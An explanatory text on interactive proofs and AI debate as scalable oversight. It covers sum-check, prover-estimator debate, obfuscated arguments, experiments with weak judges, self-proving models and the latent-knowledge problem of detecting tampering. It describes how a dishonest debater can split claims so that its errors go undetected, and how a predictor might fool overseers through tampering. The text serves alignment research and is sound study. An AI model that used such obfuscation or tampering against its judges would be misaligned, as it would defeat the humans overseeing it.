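A certificate is fixed before the verifier reads it. If the verifier can also ask questions, choosing each one at random after receiving the previous answer, it can confirm claims that probably have no short certificate. One is that a reporter tracks its target variable on all 2ⁿ inputs. The party answering can be far more powerful than the verifier and completely untrustworthy.

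### Catching a false claim with random questions

In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a polynomial-time verifier of a claim. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover can convince it of a false one, except with small probability. If that probability is one half, 20 independent repetitions reduce it to less than one in a million.

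The three-clause formula from the earlier reduction is true on three of its eight inputs, and the reporter built from it fails on exactly those three. A prover can establish this count without showing the verifier the table. The verifier first replaces the formula with a polynomial that has the same values when every variable is 0 or 1:

F(a, b, c) = [1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)] × [1 − a(1 − c)] × [1 − b(1 − c)].

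F also has values at numbers other than 0 and 1, where the formula has none, and the verifier uses them in its questions. In each round, the prover leaves one variable open, sums F over the remaining variables, and sends the verifier the resulting polynomial in the open variable. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the previous claim, then replaces the open variable with a random number.

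| Round | Prover's polynomial | Verifier's check | Random choice | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 2a − a² | 1 + 2 = 3 | a = 5 | −14 |
| 2 | −15 + 32b − 16b² | −15 + 1 = −14 | b = 2 | −15 |
| 3 | −12 + 39c − 30c² | −12 − 3 = −15 | c = 3 | −165 |

Finally the verifier computes F(5, 2, 3) = (−3) × 11 × 5 = −165 itself, and accepts because the numbers match.

Suppose instead that the prover falsely claims the reporter never fails, so the total is 0. The values of its first polynomial at 0 and 1 must then add up to 0, so the polynomial differs from the true one. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points. If the verifier works modulo a prime near 2⁶¹ and draws its random numbers from all the integers from 0 up to that prime, the chance that it picks one of these points in any one round is below one in 10¹⁸. If it doesn't pick one, the next claim is also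 false, and the same argument applies in the next round. If it never picks one, the verifier ends up comparing a false value with the true value of F and rejects the proof.

This *sum-check* method takes one round per variable, so a formula with 300 variables needs 300 rounds instead of 2³⁰⁰ evaluations. According to the survey *State of the Art Report* (2023), Adi Shamir extended the approach in 1992 to prove that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. PSPACE includes all of coNP, so tracking has an interactive proof even if it has no short certificate.

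The verifier does little work, but the prover may have to do a lot. To write down the first polynomial for 300 variables, the prover has to add up F over 2²⁹⁹ combinations, and no known shortcut works for every formula. The theorem helps in practice when the problem has structure that makes the prover's task manageable. For example, *iSMC* (2026) adds interactive certification to a model checker, a tool that verifies properties of systems with finitely many states.

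### Two systems that dispute a sum

A second untrusted system can take over part of the work. Suppose that a claimant says a list of 1,048,576 numbers adds up to 5,242,881, when the true total is 5,242,880. The verifier doesn't want to do a million additions, so it lets an opponent challenge the claim:

1. The claimant splits the list into two halves of 524,288 numbers and states a subtotal for each. The verifier checks that the subtotals add up to 5,242,881. Since that total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong.
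2. The opponent picks the half whose subtotal it says is wrong.
3. The claimant splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats.
4. After 20 rounds a single number remains. The verifier looks it up in the list.

The verifier does 20 additions and one lookup. If the original total is wrong and the opponent always picks a half with a wrong subtotal, the last number will not match the list. If the total is right and the claimant gives correct subtotals, the opponent loses because there is no false claim to pick. Without an opponent, a verifier that picked halves at random would have a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of finding a single wrong number.

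Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this kind of *debate* in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. One system defends the change, and another says that a particular function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to which version of a library runs in production, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the code.

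Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate between optimal players lets a polynomial-time judge decide any problem in PSPACE. Optimal play is a strong assumption, as the earlier example of the vault with the hashed password shows. The human simulator there fails only on plans that contain the password. If a claimant says that the simulator tracks the diamond, an optimal opponent refutes this in one move by naming such a plan. A real opponent could not find the password, so the false claim would go unrefuted.

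Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in 2023 with *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest player needs only polynomial time even if the dishonest one uses exponential time. The claimant must write out its whole argument in steps a person could judge. In the sum example, it would write down every running total, and the opponent would do the same additions and point to the first wrong total. Each system does about a million additions, and the verifier does one. But the method covers fewer problems than debate with optimal players, because it excludes any argument too long to write out.

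### Obfuscated arguments

In the dispute about the sum, the opponent can calculate every subtotal. A dishonest claimant can prevent this by splitting its claim differently. Beth Barnes described this problem with an example from arithmetic in 2020, after it arose in debate experiments.

Let x be the product of two random 1,024-bit primes. A claimant says that x is prime, splits the numbers between 1 and x into intervals, and says that no interval contains a factor of x. The opponent can run the Miller–Rabin test, described earlier, and learn almost at once that x is composite, so it knows that at least one interval contains a factor. But to pick the right interval it would have to factorise x, and the security of the widely used RSA encryption system depends on nobody being able to do this for such numbers. The claimant has split an easy question into hard ones, so both sides know that the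 argument is wrong but neither can find the error.

Changing the rule about who wins doesn't help. If the claimant wins whenever the opponent fails to find an error, it can win with this argument. If the claimant loses whenever it can't settle every subclaim, it also loses when x is prime and the same argument is correct. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring the list of roughly 2²⁰⁴⁸ numbers to be written out, which nobody can do, but this also excludes the correct argument.

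### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied in 2025 with a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the error. The claimant, now called the prover, still splits claims into subclaims. The opponent, called the *estimator*, only says how likely various combinations of true and false subclaims are. One round works as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability p for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, which sets s to 1, −1 or 0.
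2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw from these probabilities picks one combination. Let M be 1 if that combination supports the current claim and 0 if it doesn't.
5. The prover receives s × (M − p), multiplied by a weight that increases from round to round, and the estimator loses the same amount.
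6. The prover chooses the subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgment replaces M. The prover also receives a small reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator assigns probability 0 to the main claim and an equal chance to each subclaim of being the only false one. Every draw therefore contains one false subclaim, so M = 0 and the prover gains nothing from this check. Each subclaim has an estimated probability of 0.9. If the prover challenges one of these estimates as too low and human judgment settles whether the subclaim is true, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once. The estimator wins because its probabilities are accurate, which leaves the prover with an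 average gain of zero.

A dishonest estimator could use the same probabilities against a true claim whose ten subclaims are all true. It would be completely wrong about the main claim, but wrong by only 0.1 about each subclaim. The honest prover's guarantee therefore depends on *ρ-stability*. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A claim that requires all ten subclaims to be true has ρ = 10. Evidence that accumulates is more stable. If 600 of 900 studies find that a drug works, overturning a random 150 of the 600 removes the majority. Each positive study then has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, so ρ = 4. The protocol multiplies the weight by ρ in each round to make up for the smaller errors that the prover can expose in the subclaims.

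Let d be the number of levels of splitting. The main theorem has two parts:

- If the splits are ρ-stable and the prover can answer every subclaim that arises, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, however powerful the estimator is.
- For every prover there is an estimator, needing only moderately more computation, that limits the prover's average reward to (share of questions it answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where η is a chosen tolerance.

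The limit on a dishonest prover doesn't depend on stability, so if no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects true claims but still doesn't reward false ones. From the two parts, Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator responds as well as it can to a fixed prover, the prover answers a fraction of more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. The result requires that stability and answerable subclaims each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions, which is about two in a billion for ρ = 4, d = 10 and ε = 0.01.

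The saving in computation is also limited. The estimator's size in the proof grows in proportion to 2³ᵠ/η². Detecting the loss from wrong answers requires η to be about ε/ρᵈ⁺¹, so the size grows roughly as ρ²ᵈ. The fully written argument has about qᵈ steps, so the bound guarantees a saving on long arguments only if ρ² is less than q. With ρ = 4, each claim must have at least 17 subclaims, which makes the factor 2³ᵠ at least about 2 × 10¹⁵. This is only an upper bound, and nobody has shown that the estimator needs to be this large.

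The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the construction uses the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it on a hard question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't know whether ordinary training finds such an estimator, whether stability is necessary, or which natural problems have stable arguments. They suggest that scientific evidence may often be stable, but that mathematical proof usually isn't, because one bad step ruins a proof. They therefore suggest that a debate protocol could require debaters to give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims. The earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error that the July 2026 version corrects.

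Tracking is difficult to prove with this protocol. "The report is right on all 2ⁿ plans" is true only if it holds for both halves of the plans, so repeatedly halving the set of plans gives ρ = 2 at each of n levels. For n = 300, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/2³⁰¹, which is too small for training to distinguish from zero. An argument from the code can be much shorter, as with the one-line proof for `return z`.

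### Experiments with weaker judges

These theorems assume that the verifier carries out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines how such guarantees change when the checker is a person who may make mistakes. If someone did the 21 checks in the sum dispute by hand, with an independent 1% chance of error in each, the chance of at least one error would be 19%. Repeating the checks reduces random errors but doesn't remove a bias that affects every judgment.

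*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether a critic helps a weaker language model judge a stronger one's answers. It uses 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. In the baseline, called consultancy, the stronger model argues for its own answer unopposed. In debate, a critic can agree or disagree with the stronger model. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

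| Stronger model / judge | Task | Solved alone: stronger model / judge | Change in score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | programming | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
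| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | programming | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often. In these pairings the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairings, so five pairings can't show which one matters more. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. The results therefore support giving a judge one independent critique, but they don't test the long, narrowing disputes that the theorems describe.

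Elasky and colleagues also summarise earlier work. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge, while Kenton and colleagues found weak or no effects when the judge could see everything. In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

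Debate may help human judges more reliably than it helps weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), participants judged claims about 10 scientific and technological discoveries that required expert knowledge. Debate made people more accurate, especially those who were initially less confident. Its effects on weaker language models ranged from significant improvement to decline. In all of this work the experimenters knew the right answers, but nobody would know the right answer for a latent variable.

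### Models that prove single answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained a network to give a proof with each answer. The task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 252 and 198 the answer is 18, and the proof is the pair of numbers 4 and −5, because

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

The verifier checks that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 18 and can't be larger than 18, which means no proof exists for a wrong answer. The verifier asks no questions here, so the proof is a certificate, but the definition of a *self-proving model* also allows several rounds of questions.

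The network had 6.3 million parameters. The researchers trained it in several ways and tested it on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

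Training with rewards took about four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for training with intermediate steps. The best model left 4% of its answers unproved, including some correct ones. A user would have to ask again or find those answers another way.

Proving each answer separately avoids the main difficulty with tracking, which is the need to cover every input. The user needs proofs only for the inputs that come up. The model can fail on any number of inputs without deceiving the user, because the verifier rejects false proofs on every input. This holds even when a planner searches for inputs on which the model fails, as in the vault.

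The drawback is that somebody has to write a verifier for the task and prove it sound. Amit and colleagues also trained a separate model for each task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies trained verifiers, which could extend the idea to tasks where nobody can write one. That approach assumes only query access to the prover and gives weaker guarantees than the compact proofs in the previous section, which use the network's weights.

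### The step that nobody can check

Suppose the vault's owners want a proof that the diamond will be safe under one particular plan. The system could split this into three claims:

1. On this plan, the predictor's computation reaches the state z.
2. In that state, the quantity v equals 1.
3. When v equals 1, the diamond is in the vault.

Existing methods can check the first claim. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), the two parties agree on a transformer, and an interactive protocol based on sum-check then confirms that an output came from it. If the output is wrong, the checks lead back through the layers to a false claim about a polynomial. Once someone has defined v, checking the second claim only requires looking up or computing a value.

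The third claim is about what v means. The dispute over the sum was settled by checking a number in a list that both sides accepted, but no such list exists for meanings. A debate about the third claim ends in questions that people have to answer from the evidence they can see, and neither the footage nor the cases where they know the truth can distinguish the internal bit from the image bit.

The theorems about debate have the same limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the correct answer as the result of a computation that consults human judgment for its basic facts. If tampering fools people about each of those facts, the "correct" answer is that the diamond is safe. A debater that is honest in the theorems' sense would then give the same answer as a human simulator with excellent assistants.

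Christiano argued in 2022 that debate has the same problem for a related reason. To use debate for planning, developers would search for hypotheses about the world that people can evaluate with AI help, and keep those that predict best. But an opaque network may predict better than any such hypothesis. Debaters who want accurate predictions would then have to rely on the network, and they would end up arguing about whether its forecast of a safe diamond is due to tampering. Settling that argument requires eliciting the network's latent knowledge, which is the task debate was supposed to solve.

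The best reply is that the owners only need an opponent that can raise justified doubts, because they can reject any plan with an unresolved one. They don't need to settle what v means in every case. In the toy vault, the opponent can show that z = 0 on the disputed plan. It can also show that changing z changes the image whenever no photograph is present, and people can confirm this on cases they understand. This doesn't prove that z represents the diamond, but it is enough reason to reject the plan. Christiano accepted that a failure of debate might only make systems less capable, rather than lead to tampering, but he worried that developers would abandon a safe method that performed much worse than its rivals.

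This reply works only if the opponent can find the relevant value. If no efficient procedure distinguishes tampering from honest protection, the opponent can't point to anything specific, and its objections would apply equally to good plans. The owners would then have to reject every plan that relies on the predictor or accept some risk of losing the diamond.
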